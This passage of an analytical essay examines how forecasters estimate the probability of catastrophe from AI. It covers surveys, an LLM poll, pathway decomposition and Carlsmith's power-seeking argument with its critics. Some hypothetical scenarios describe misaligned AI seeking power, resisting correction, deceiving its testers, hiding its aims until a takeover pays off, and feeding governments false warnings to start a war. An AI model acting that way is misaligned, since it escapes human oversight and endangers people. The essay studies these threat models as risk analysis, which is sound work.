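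Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially moved the other in four months of debate, despite incentives to share their best arguments. If the disagreement had come from one side not knowing some fact, four months should have been enough for the other side to share it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so later events haven't settled the disagreement either.

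The tournament's figures have two advantages over those from AI Impacts. They refer to extinction itself, with a deadline, and the participants spent months on the subject. The experts' 3% is also compatible with the researchers' 5%, since the AI Impacts question included disempowerment and had no end date. The tournament's biggest weakness today is its age. Forecasters last updated their estimates on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, and someone who put the risk at 0.38% then might give a very different number now.

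*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a standing panel that the institute now also runs. On questions about AI progress generally, the researchers found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between people, and the other half from the uncertainty that each person expressed. A survey that collects only one number from each respondent doesn't measure that uncertainty. Someone who answers 10% may be confident that the risk is close to 10%, or may have little idea what it is.

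In late spring 2026 the institute asked the panel about AI killing at least 10% of the world's population. A Bloomberg article, which Insider.gr carried in Greek, called the institute's polls the best available attempt at forecasting the subject. The article's answer to whether AI will kill everyone was "probably not", but it described the odds as still worryingly high. Like the answers to the similar question in the tournament, the panel's answer can only give an upper limit on the probability of extinction.

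### Asking language models

In November 2026 Julian Kauk, a psychologist at the University of Jena, put the general AI Impacts question word for word to 241 large language models from 33 developers. He asked for a probability, a 90% interval around it, a short explanation and the most likely cause from a list of four. Each model answered five times at every reasoning setting it offered. The survey cost about $35 in total.

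The median answer was 10.0% and the mean 10.2%. The middle 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for human researchers. At default settings, the models chose loss of control over AI as the cause in 88% of answers, competition between developers or states in 10%, accidents within organisations in 1%, and malicious use in almost none.

The agreement among these 241 answers would be good evidence only if the models had reached them independently, and they almost certainly didn't. The models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, which probably include the AI Impacts results and many articles about them. Kauk found that 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Developers also train their models to give measured answers on contentious subjects, and 10% is such an answer. Kauk thinks the figure is unlikely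 to be an independent judgment and warns that the models may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among humans.

There is a standard formula for how little a crowd adds when its members share their errors. If the errors of any two members have correlation ρ, the average of n estimates is only as reliable as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors of 241 models have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their forecasts are worth about two independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, they are worth fewer than ten. Nobody has measured the correlation, because that would require knowing the true risk, but it could easily be at the higher end of this range because the models share so much training data.

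Human surveys have this problem too, because AI researchers read the same papers and talk to each other. At a correlation of 0.1, the 1,321 people who answered the general question would also provide only about as much information as ten independent judges. We can learn precisely what researchers think from a large sample, but much less about whether they are right.

Some of Kauk's other results are harder to explain as simple repetition of published estimates. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. More reasoning left the central estimate almost unchanged but raised the upper end of the interval. Kauk raises the possibility that newer systems have some knowledge of their own abilities, and proposes withholding published estimates from a model's training to see whether the 10% persists. Until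 someone runs this test, a forecaster who has already accounted for the AI Impacts survey should not change her estimate because of the models, since she would largely be counting the same researchers twice.

The 88% deserves the same caution, also because of how Kauk's prompt listed the causes. It allowed only one choice and put war under competition instead of listing it separately. The outcome also included permanent disempowerment, which already sounds like loss of control. AI Impacts hasn't given that list to the researchers it surveys, but in the 2024 wave it asked them how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. Between 69% and 72% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for dangerous groups getting powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and fewer than half did for powerful AI systems with the wrong goals. These answers measure concern rather than probability,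 and a scenario can merit concern without threatening everyone. Still, the researchers' worries were spread much more widely than the models' answers.

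## Dividing the risk into pathways

To see what makes up her estimate, a forecaster can divide the risk into pathways, which are distinct causal routes from advanced AI to catastrophe, and estimate each one rather than only the total, as in a survey. Axios calls "doom" a catch-all for several such routes, from criminals who weaponise AI to systems that escape human control. Judging them takes different kinds of knowledge. A virologist may be able to judge how far a designed pathogen would spread without knowing how AI systems acquire aims. Separate estimates let her correct the part she understands, which she can't do with a single total.

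The division should leave nothing out and count nothing twice. Statisticians call a division that meets both conditions a partition.

### Adding pathways together

When at most one of the pathways can happen, their probabilities simply add up:

P(catastrophe) = P(A) + P(B) + P(C) + …

With invented numbers, 5% for misaligned AI, 1% for a pathogen and 2% for war make 8%.

When pathways can happen together, the sum is too high, because it counts the shared cases twice. The forecaster has to subtract them:

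P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Christiano estimates a 22% probability of AI takeover, a 20% probability that most humans die, and an 11% probability that both happen, so the probability of at least one is 22 + 20 − 11 = 31%.

The total risk can depend heavily on how much the pathways overlap. If four pathways have a probability of 10% each and never coincide, the total is 40%. If they are independent, so that one happening makes the others neither more nor less likely, the total is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. If all four would happen in exactly the same futures, the total is only 10%. For pathways of 1% each, independence would lower the total only from 4% to 3.94%, so people with low estimates can mostly ignore the problem. People with high estimates need to account for overlap, which means estimating eleven different overlaps for four pathways. It is usually easier to redefine the pathways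 so that they exclude each other.

*Varieties of Doom*, an essay by a writer who used to put his P(doom) at 12% in private, objects to tidy divisions of this kind. He describes doom as seven interlocking layers, from a loss of purpose when machines do everything better to extermination by a successor species, and says the layers are not independent. That is a good reason not to multiply their probabilities as if they were, but we can still add the probabilities of pathways that are mutually exclusive. For example, a reckless race between states could raise the probability of a takeover, a plague and a war, and we could still add the three estimates as long as we counted each future in only one of them.

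### Which catastrophe happens first

Humanity can go extinct only once, so an early extinction rules out a later one. Suppose war has a 10% chance of killing everyone in the 2030s, and misaligned AI has a 20% chance of doing so in the 2040s if anyone is still alive. The total risk is 10% + 0.9 × 20% = 28%. Simply adding 10% and 20% would give 30%, which double-counts the 2% of futures in which AI would have killed everyone if war hadn't done so first.

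If both dangers are present in the same years, the forecaster can work with annual rates. Let a and b be the constant rates of two dangers, and T the number of years. Then:

P(A happens first, within T years) = a / (a + b) × (1 − e^(−(a + b)T))

The bracket on the right is the chance that either event happens, and the fraction is A's share of that chance. At rates of 1% a year for takeover and 0.5% for a pandemic, the total over fifty years is about 53%, with 35 percentage points from takeover and 18 from the pandemic. Estimating each danger as if the other didn't exist gives 39% and 22%, which add up to 61%.

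If a perfect safety method removed the takeover risk in this example, the total would fall from 53% to 22%, or by 31 points instead of 35. The other four points are cases where people would escape the AI but die in the pandemic.

The rule also depends on which event the forecaster is estimating. An AI takeover that leaves people alive is already an existential catastrophe, so the total for existential catastrophe doesn't need to account for what happens afterward. The total for extinction does, because something could still kill the survivors.

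### A misaligned AI that provokes a war

Suppose a misaligned AI system feeds false warnings to two governments because a nuclear war would remove its opponents. The governments believe the warnings and launch. An AI specialist would probably call this a takeover attempt, and a nuclear strategist would call it a war. Both would be right, so the forecaster needs a rule of attribution, chosen in advance, for which pathway to count such cases under.

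She could go by whose aims set events in motion, or by who carried out the killing. Say she gives 8% to catastrophes from misaligned AI without a war, 3% to wars without misaligned AI, and 2% to wars that a misaligned AI provokes:

| Rule | Misaligned AI | War | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go by whose aims set events in motion | 10% | 3% | 13% |
| Go by who did the killing | 8% | 5% | 13% |
| No rule, and both specialists count the shared cases | 10% | 5% | 15% |
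| No rule, and each specialist leaves them to the other | 8% | 3% | 11% |

Both rules give the correct total, but they give different impressions of how dangerous war is. Two people can therefore agree about every possible future and still disagree about whether war deserves more attention than misalignment.

Estimates of biological risk can also overlap with estimates of AI takeover. One participant in an online discussion put the chance of an engineered pandemic within ten years at 15%, but explained that most of this came from scenarios in which misaligned AI then hunts down the survivors. Adding that 15% to an estimate for AI takeover would count most of it twice.

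Dividing the risk by the aims that set events in motion usually works better for a forecaster who also wants to know what would reduce it. In the example, better nuclear hotlines might stop one war, but the AI system would still exist and would look for another way.

### What the published divisions split on

Researchers have published many lists of AI risks, and most were not designed for adding up. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, sort dangers by cause:

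- malicious use, where people intend the harm
- an AI race, where competition pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe systems
- organisational risks, where accidents happen inside the bodies that build or run AI
- rogue AIs, where the trouble comes from the system's own aims

One catastrophe can easily have all four causes. For example, a company in a race might neglect safety, thieves might steal its model and release it on purpose, and the model might turn out to have aims of its own. Hendrycks and his co-authors list the theft of AI systems under organisational risks and the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents under malicious use. Dividing the risk by cause makes sense in a guide to prevention, because each cause is a place to intervene. But a forecaster who added the probabilities of the four causes would count this catastrophe four times.

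Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, set out to leave no gaps. They borrowed the method from fault trees, which safety engineers use to check that they have considered every way a system can fail. Each branching point asks a yes-or-no question, so every case must end up somewhere:

1. Is there a unified group that is mainly accountable for creating the AI? If not, the harm is type 1, diffusion of responsibility.
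2. Did the creators expect a major impact on society? If not, it is type 2, "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect a substantial risk? If not, it is type 3, "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend harm? If not, it is type 4, willful indifference.
5. Were they acting for a state? If not, it is type 5, criminal weaponisation, and if so, type 6, state weaponisation.

The types cover every case and don't overlap. Critch and Russell point out that this doesn't guarantee they are useful, since sorting disasters by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also meet both conditions. They chose accountability because it helps show where a policy might work. It is less convenient for estimating extinction, because a takeover by misaligned AI could be any of the first four types, depending on who built the system and what they expected. Taken literally, the questions also exclude the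 case of a terrorist who makes a pathogen with a company's chatbot from criminal weaponisation, because the chatbot's creators intended no harm.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that Critch and Russell's tree doesn't classify catastrophes by whether humans are involved in causing them, or by how many are, and doesn't explicitly consider the killing of everyone. Their subject was harm to society, which includes outcomes far milder than extinction.

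*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes six risks along seven dimensions, such as whether anyone intends the harm and whether a human or an AI causes it. The six risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict. For each one, Chin traces a path from a hazard through an event to a consequence. In the path for sudden loss of control, a superintelligent AI makes bioweapons and drones, and humanity dies out. Sorting by weapon would group this path with the biological cases, but they differ in who acts, which is an AI in the first and humans in the second. Chin gives no probabilities and doesn't claim that the list is complete. Chin adds that real risks can combine, for instance when an AI race leads an authoritarian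 regime to launch a cyberattack on another state's autonomous weapons.

### Breakdowns with numbers

In August 2020, 75 of 135 invited AI safety and governance researchers responded to a survey. They were asked to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause. Three involved AI systems taking control or gradually moving the future away from what people want. The other two were war and deliberate misuse, with a further option for anything else.

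The descriptions included rules for deciding which scenario a case belonged to. For example, misuse in a war that would not have happened without AI counted as war. The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other".

The respondents behind those medians disagreed widely. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less. The medians add up to at most 82.5%, although the scenarios and the "other" box should cover everything. Medians of parts need not add up to the median of the whole, so these figures can't be used directly to divide the risk. When each respondent's answers for the three AI-control scenarios were added first, the median was 50%, well above the 30–37.5% from adding the medians. Most respondents worked at organisations that exist to study such risks, and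 they rated their own confidence at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

All these figures are conditional on a catastrophe occurring. A forecaster who puts the probability of existential catastrophe from AI at 10% and attributes 50% of that risk to AI taking control would put the probability of that pathway at 5%.

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a 2023 entry in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, starts with a total risk and divides it into parts. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 38% chance that the world's population would fall by at least a tenth within some five-year period by 2100, and a 46% chance that such a catastrophe, if it happened, would be due to an AI failure. Multiplying these gives a 17% chance of an AI catastrophe. The entry then divides this by 65%, its minimum estimate of the chance of AGI by 2070,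 to get a 26% chance of an AI catastrophe given AGI by that date.

A tree then spreads the 26% over sixteen kinds of world. It splits on how intense competition is, how quickly AI improves, whether one system or several dominate, and whether the AI is misaligned. Given a catastrophe, the kind with intense competition, fast progress, one dominant system and misaligned AI has a share of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 12.6%. For each kind, the contestants estimated how often the catastrophe would come from loss of control and how often humanity could recover. Their results were:

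| | Loss of control | Other routes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity can't recover | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
| Humanity recovers | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% |

Half of the existential risk in the model therefore comes from routes other than loss of control, mainly nuclear war and engineered pandemics that AI makes worse. Their share is this large even though the model counts a nuclear war as loss of control if a misaligned, power-seeking AI led to it by muddling people's judgment.

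The inputs are less reliable than the tree's structure. Dividing by 65% assumes that every AI catastrophe by 2100 happens in a world that had AGI by 2070, which raises the 26%. The starting event requires a tenth of humanity to die, so the total excludes a bloodless takeover, even though that would be an existential catastrophe. Some Metaculus users may also have classified an AI-designed plague as a biological catastrophe instead of an AI catastrophe. If many did, the 26% omits cases that the "other routes" column is meant to include.

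Some forecasters estimate the risk from each pathway and add the results. One critic of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, and about an 8% chance that AI is used to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in some other way. If the two outcomes are mutually exclusive, the total is about 10.6%. He gets the 2.6% by multiplying the chances that each of five safeguards fails, much as the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of a chain of premises. He gives no such calculation for the 8%, although it is about three times as large.

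Herrington, in *We made a map of the doom debate* (2026), presents a tree that lets people enter their own numbers. He and his colleagues at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, built it on one formula, in which E is the catastrophe and A is the set of worlds where AI makes it more likely:

P(E) = P(A) × P(E | A) + P(not A) × P(E | not A)

The AI worlds divide again by whether most of the danger comes from one system or several. Those with one dangerous system divide by whether that system has an internal model of the danger, and then by whether it expects the catastrophe. Working through these divisions led the team to take more seriously a case it had barely considered, in which a powerful and otherwise aligned AI makes a terrible mistake.

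The site can also compare two people's trees. In the team's example, A gives a 10% chance of catastrophe if the danger comes from several systems, and B gives 15%. Adopting B's figure, which is five percentage points higher, would raise A's total by 2.2 points, so A must put the chance that the danger comes from several systems at 2.2/5, or 44%.

The team doesn't give its own total, and the site's ready-made worldviews of famous people are AI-generated guesses that those people haven't endorsed. Commenters complained that the tree leaves out what they care about most, such as how hard alignment is and whether governments will ban dangerous development. The top-level AI branch also doesn't measure catastrophe caused by AI, because in a world where AI makes catastrophe more likely, an unrelated disaster could still end humanity. The team admits it found this boundary hard to define.

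Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a shorter breakdown in *My AI Opinions* (2026). It turns on a point of no return, after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. Given the current amount of safety work, he thinks there is a 20% chance that the first AIs to cross this point will want to do so. If they don't eliminate humanity, he sees an additional 30% chance of some other permanent loss of human potential. The 30% applies only to the remaining 80% of futures:

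0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.44

A reader who simply added the two numbers would get 50%.

The 44% is not a probability of extinction. Alexander's first question is about what the AIs would want, and even if humans couldn't stop them, some other AI conceivably might. His second group mixes partly misaligned AI, a regime with abhorrent values, a bioweapon that kills everyone, and nuclear war. People would survive many of these outcomes.

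The order is also slightly off. He describes the bioweapon and the war as things that could go wrong on the way to superintelligence, so they could happen before any AI crosses the point of no return. A calculation based strictly on which happens first would start with them. That would probably change the total very little, but the 20% would then apply only to futures in which humanity had survived them.

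Set side by side, the breakdowns have something in common:

| Source | AI takes control or wants humans gone | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | 22% | 24% | 46% |
| *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
| Critic of Yudkowsky and Soares | 2.6% | about 8% | about 10.6% |
| Alexander, in *My AI Opinions* | 20% | 24% | 44% |

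The totals differ by a factor of four, but in every row at least half of the risk lies outside the scenario that gets the most attention. The rows don't all divide the risk in quite the same place, since Alexander's "everything else" includes partly misaligned AI. The estimates are also the opinions of four people who read much the same things. Still, anyone who quotes only a takeover estimate as P(doom) may be leaving out half of the risk these forecasters see.

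Splitting the risk can also distort estimates. Naming a mechanism can raise people's answers, as it may have done in the AI Impacts survey, and a forecaster who lists twenty pathways and is reluctant to put any of them below 1% will end up with a total of at least 20%. An easy check is to compare the sum with the total she would have given before splitting. If they are far apart, one of them needs to change.

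### Four pathways and a remainder

A short list is easier to keep free of overlaps. The four pathways below are a working division, and each catastrophe belongs to the first question that gets a yes:

1. Did misaligned AI bring it about by taking power? The most feared version involves a decisive weapon, a new weapon that lets its holder defeat all opponents at once. A takeover without one counts as well, and so does a plague or a war that the AI started for its own ends.
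2. Did it come from a war between coalitions, meaning groups of states, firms, people or AI systems that act together against each other? This covers any weapon they use, including pathogens.
3. Did people use AI to make and release a pathogen outside such a war?
4. Did humanity suffer a permanent loss of wisdom, a decline in its collective ability to judge what is true and good and to act on it?

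Accidents with military AI show why the first question mentions taking power. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* lists automated systems that miscalculate and unintentionally escalate a conflict as one way AI could cause or worsen a war. Such a system malfunctions without trying to take power, so the resulting catastrophe counts as war.

For some catastrophes, the answer to all four questions is no. A dictator might use perfectly obedient AI to make his rule permanent without a war, or an aligned system might make the kind of mistake that Herrington's team came to worry about. The forecaster needs a fifth line for these, and its probability shouldn't be zero, since the researchers in 2020 put a median of 20% on "other".

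Loss of wisdom is the hardest pathway to keep separate, because foolish decisions could also cause the other three. If confused leaders blunder into a war that kills everyone, the catastrophe counts as war. Loss of wisdom covers only the cases where bad judgment ruins the future by itself. A forecaster could therefore give it a low probability and still think that better judgment would reduce the total risk more than anything else.

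Christiano comes closest to giving a probability for each pathway on this list. His 22% for takeover matches the first pathway, his 9% for mass death without takeover roughly covers the next two together, and his last 15% belongs to the fourth pathway or the remainder. Most people survive in more than half of these cases, so a forecaster who wants the probability of extinction has to estimate separately how often each pathway ends in extinction.

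## The probability that misaligned AI takes power

Most people who estimate the chance of an AI takeover give a single number and explain little of their reasoning. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the question into six premises and gives a probability and reasons for each, so readers who disagree can see which premises they dispute.

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to estimate the chance that power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. His worry starts from the idea that power helps with almost any aim. An AI system will usually do better at a task if it has more money and more computers, and if nobody can switch it off. If its aim conflicts with ours, it has a reason to resist correction. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

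He is more cautious about the popular comparison with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also couldn't influence how humans evolved, whereas people can shape the AI systems they build.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They understand what they could do with power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

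Each probability below assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The running product is the share of possible futures that could still end in catastrophe, and the last column is the share that avoids it at that step.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product | Escapes here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 13% |
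| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 31.2% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all humans are permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

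The 65% for premise 1 is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, based on Open Philanthropy's research and expert opinion, and he invites readers to substitute their own. He gives premise 2 80% because he expects planning and strategic awareness to be useful in many jobs, and thinks they might also emerge as by-products of making AI more sophisticated. He withholds the other 20% mostly because collections of specialised systems could possibly do the same work without these properties.

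He found premise 3 the hardest to assess. He expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances, because developers select systems by measuring their behavior and don't directly control their aims. But a system only has to behave well in the circumstances it actually meets, which may be much easier to achieve. Training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. Ordinary testing should also catch many problems, unless the system deceives its testers, which it would do only if its goals depended on what happened after its release. However, developers may overestimate their control, or release a system they know to be risky because a competitor is about to release one.

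Carlsmith puts premise 4 at 65% because, if premises 2 and 3 hold, people would be strongly tempted to use systems that would misbehave. He doesn't go higher because he expects smaller failures to come first and serve as warnings, and because companies and governments have obvious reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes.

Total disempowerment is much worse than that, so premise 5 gets only 40%. Nuclear accidents led countries to cut back on nuclear power, and a serious AI failure might lead to recalls, laws and international agreements. But safer methods may cost more or produce weaker systems, which would put careful developers at a disadvantage. A misaligned system could also behave well for years after its release, until seizing power was worth the risk.

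Carlsmith says he hasn't thought much about premise 6. He gives a 5% chance that AI systems would create a good future after taking over. The premise doesn't require anyone to die, so his result is not a probability of extinction.

The product is about 5%:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

He would add a percentage point or two for takeovers that don't fit every premise, for example if someone accidentally released a dangerous system. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also had two general doubts. The argument describes a very specific future, and such visions usually turn out wrong. Most of the people he discusses the subject with are also worried about it, which may have affected his judgment.

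In May 2022 he raised the total to above 10% but left the six original figures in the text. Greater confidence in AI progress alone can't explain the change, because the product would be only 9.9% even with premises 1 and 2 at 100%. He must also have raised a later premise or his allowance for other kinds of takeover.

The estimate also depends on the 2070 deadline. More than a third of the safe futures in the table count as safe only because APS systems aren't feasible by 2070, and a catastrophe could still follow in, say, 2080. If such systems are feasible by the deadline, his original figures imply a risk of 7.9%.

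### What the reviewers thought

*Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects public reviews of Carlsmith's draft. Twelve reviewers gave a total, and these ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of just under 3%. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to 21 superforecasters. This table compares their answers with those of Carlsmith and five of the reviewers:

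| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Carlsmith (2021) | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
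| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Moderate disagreements about the premises can produce a much larger one about the total probability. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, and Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, differ by a factor of five on premise 3 and by a factor of less than three on every other premise. But Lifland's estimates are higher on all six, so his total is about 74 times Garfinkel's.

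The philosopher David Thorstad is an outlier because of his figures for premises 3 and 5. He questions the idea that agents with very different goals would all seek power. His paper *What power seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges to mathematical results meant to support that idea. But doubts about a theorem do not by themselves justify a figure as low as 0.1%, since a system could learn to seek power in training even if no theorem proved that it must.

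The superforecasters' answers, which Carlsmith discusses in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, show most clearly that the disagreement is mainly about premises 4 to 6. They gave premises 1 to 3 a combined probability of 42%, twice his 21%, but their figures for premises 4 to 6 multiply to 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his 25%. Even if the first three premises hold, they saw a 75% chance that power-seeking systems would never do a trillion dollars of damage, and only a 5% chance that damage on that scale would grow into total disempowerment.

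The superforecasters also gave only 40% to premise 6, that humanity's permanent loss of power to AI would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith regards this as largely a question of ethics and sees less reason to defer to forecasters on it. The probability of takeover itself depends only on the first five premises, and comes to 5.4% for Carlsmith and about 0.5% for the superforecasters.

On a separate question, the superforecasters gave a higher estimate, a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. Much of their optimism about 2070 may therefore be about timing. Carlsmith read their arguments and moved only slightly towards their view. The experts and superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had similarly failed to persuade each other.

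### Whether long chains give answers that are too low

Some critics think the six-step method itself produced Carlsmith's low number. Yudkowsky calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, is the statistician Nate Silver's forecast about Donald Trump's campaign for the 2016 Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave him a 50% chance at each, which implies a total chance of 1 in 64, or about 1.6%. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's estimates implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination, while prediction markets gave him 74%.

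Multiplication wasn't the mistake. For any three events, it is simply true that

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Forecasters go wrong in the probabilities they assign to each stage. When estimating a later stage, they may forget to assume that the earlier ones have already happened, or they may treat a stage as necessary when there is a way around it. They may also avoid very high probabilities for fear of seeming overconfident. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that the market's view of Trump implied roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and, if he did, a 90% chance of surviving the convention, both higher than most cautious people would have estimated.

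This reluctance distorts the total more when the list of conditions is long. One commenter on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* observed that a modest forecaster could add ten trivial conditions, such as physics not destroying the universe first, and give each 99%, which would cut her total by about a tenth.

Failing to account for earlier stages can do far more damage. Suppose two premises both depend on how competent governments and companies turn out to be. If they are competent, each premise has a 10% chance of being true, and if they are incompetent, each has a 90% chance. A forecaster thinks the two cases equally likely, so on its own each premise has a probability of 50%. Multiplying 50% by 50% gives 25%, but the correct answer is

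0.5 × (0.1 × 0.1) + 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.41

If the first premise is true, we are probably in the incompetent world, and the second premise becomes 82% likely, so the forecaster should have multiplied 50% by 82%. With six premises of this kind, the correct probability that all are true is about 27%, while multiplying six factors of 50% gives 1.6%.

Dependence between premises can also lower the total. If an alarming failure makes everyone more careful, one premise coming true makes the next less likely. Suppose two premises each have a 50% chance on average, but one has a 90% chance whenever the other has a 10% chance. Their joint probability is then 9%, not the 25% that comes from multiplying the averages. A critic who says that Carlsmith ignored dependence therefore also has to say whether it raises or lowers the total.

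Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky, thinks Carlsmith's 5% estimate should be much higher. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that giving "reasonably uncertain" answers to n questions pushes the combined probability towards 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.5% for Carlsmith's six premises and 12.5% for a three-premise version in his appendix. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, so Soares suspects that the format determined much of the answer.

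Carlsmith's three-premise version is only a weak defence against this. It multiplies 65%, 35% and 20% to get 4.6%, very close to the result of his longer calculation, but he deliberately made the two consistent. He also rewrote the argument in terms of avoiding catastrophe, but Soares replied that this leaves its structure unchanged, because survival still needs only one premise to fail while catastrophe needs all of them to hold. Soares suggested trying an argument in which survival needs several things to go right. For example, humanity might need at least twenty years to prepare, an easy technical problem and a careful research culture. If these had probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival would be 22.5%. These aren't Soares's own estimates, but they show that cautious-looking numbers can also produce a very high risk.

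Carlsmith answered that arguments differ in how many separate things they require. Someone who predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you is making several predictions, whose probabilities should be multiplied. A breakdown should have one step for each real requirement of the argument, and if a hidden factor drives several premises, it should be a premise itself. This seems right in principle, but it doesn't show whether Carlsmith's own numbers are high enough.

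Their most useful disagreement is about the step from a trillion dollars of damage to total disempowerment. Soares thinks few systems could cause the first but not the second, so a serious warning is unlikely before disempowerment. He also expects people to waste any warning they do get. The coronavirus pandemic cost about $10 trillion, and he predicted that even this would not lead governments to end risky research on viruses. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling but pointed to the strong reaction against nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he would expect research bans and perhaps threats of war against countries that kept building such systems.

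He conceded that he had been thinking of raising his probability for premise 5 to reflect its connection with premise 4. Raising it from 40% to 80%, with the other premises unchanged, would increase his total from 5% to about 10%.

In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Lifland objects that asking whether a particular system takes over makes it too easy to forget everyone else who could build one. If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of releasing a system that disempowers humanity, the chance that at least one does so is 65%. He argues that forecasters should instead ask how humanity reaches a stable position from which it is unlikely to lose. Carlsmith agreed that safety requires a state in which nobody deploys such a system, but he thought that estimating the chance of a good future overall would bring in too many other dangers, including misuse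 and disasters unrelated to AI.

In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates argues the opposite, that uncertainty about each step should make us more optimistic. One low probability is enough to make the whole product low, so low-risk worlds are more common than people expect. This is right about the typical world, but it doesn't lower the average. Suppose each of six independent premises is equally likely to have a true probability of 20% or 100%. The average product is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%, while the geometric mean is only 0.8%. Someone who wants a single probability of catastrophe should use the 4.7%, because it accounts for the minority of very dangerous worlds.

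We can roughly check the size of the bias by comparing estimates that the same people made in different ways. Kokotajlo's premises multiply to 44%, but he put the total at 65%. Soares got 69% from six premises and 77% from three, and thought even the higher figure was probably too low. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their direct answer of 1%. All three gaps are in the direction Yudkowsky would predict. The evidence is weak, since Kokotajlo and Soares already believed the fallacy was real, and the medians for the premises need not multiply to the median total. Still, the higher figure in each pair is between 1.1 and 5 times the lower one, and the same adjustment would raise Carlsmith's original estimate to between 6% and 26%.

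Yudkowsky goes too far in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* when he advises against this style of reasoning altogether, because a forecaster who doesn't break down her estimate can't check it this way.

### Estimating how humanity survives

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways in which humanity might come through safely. They see four:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
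- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so powerful.
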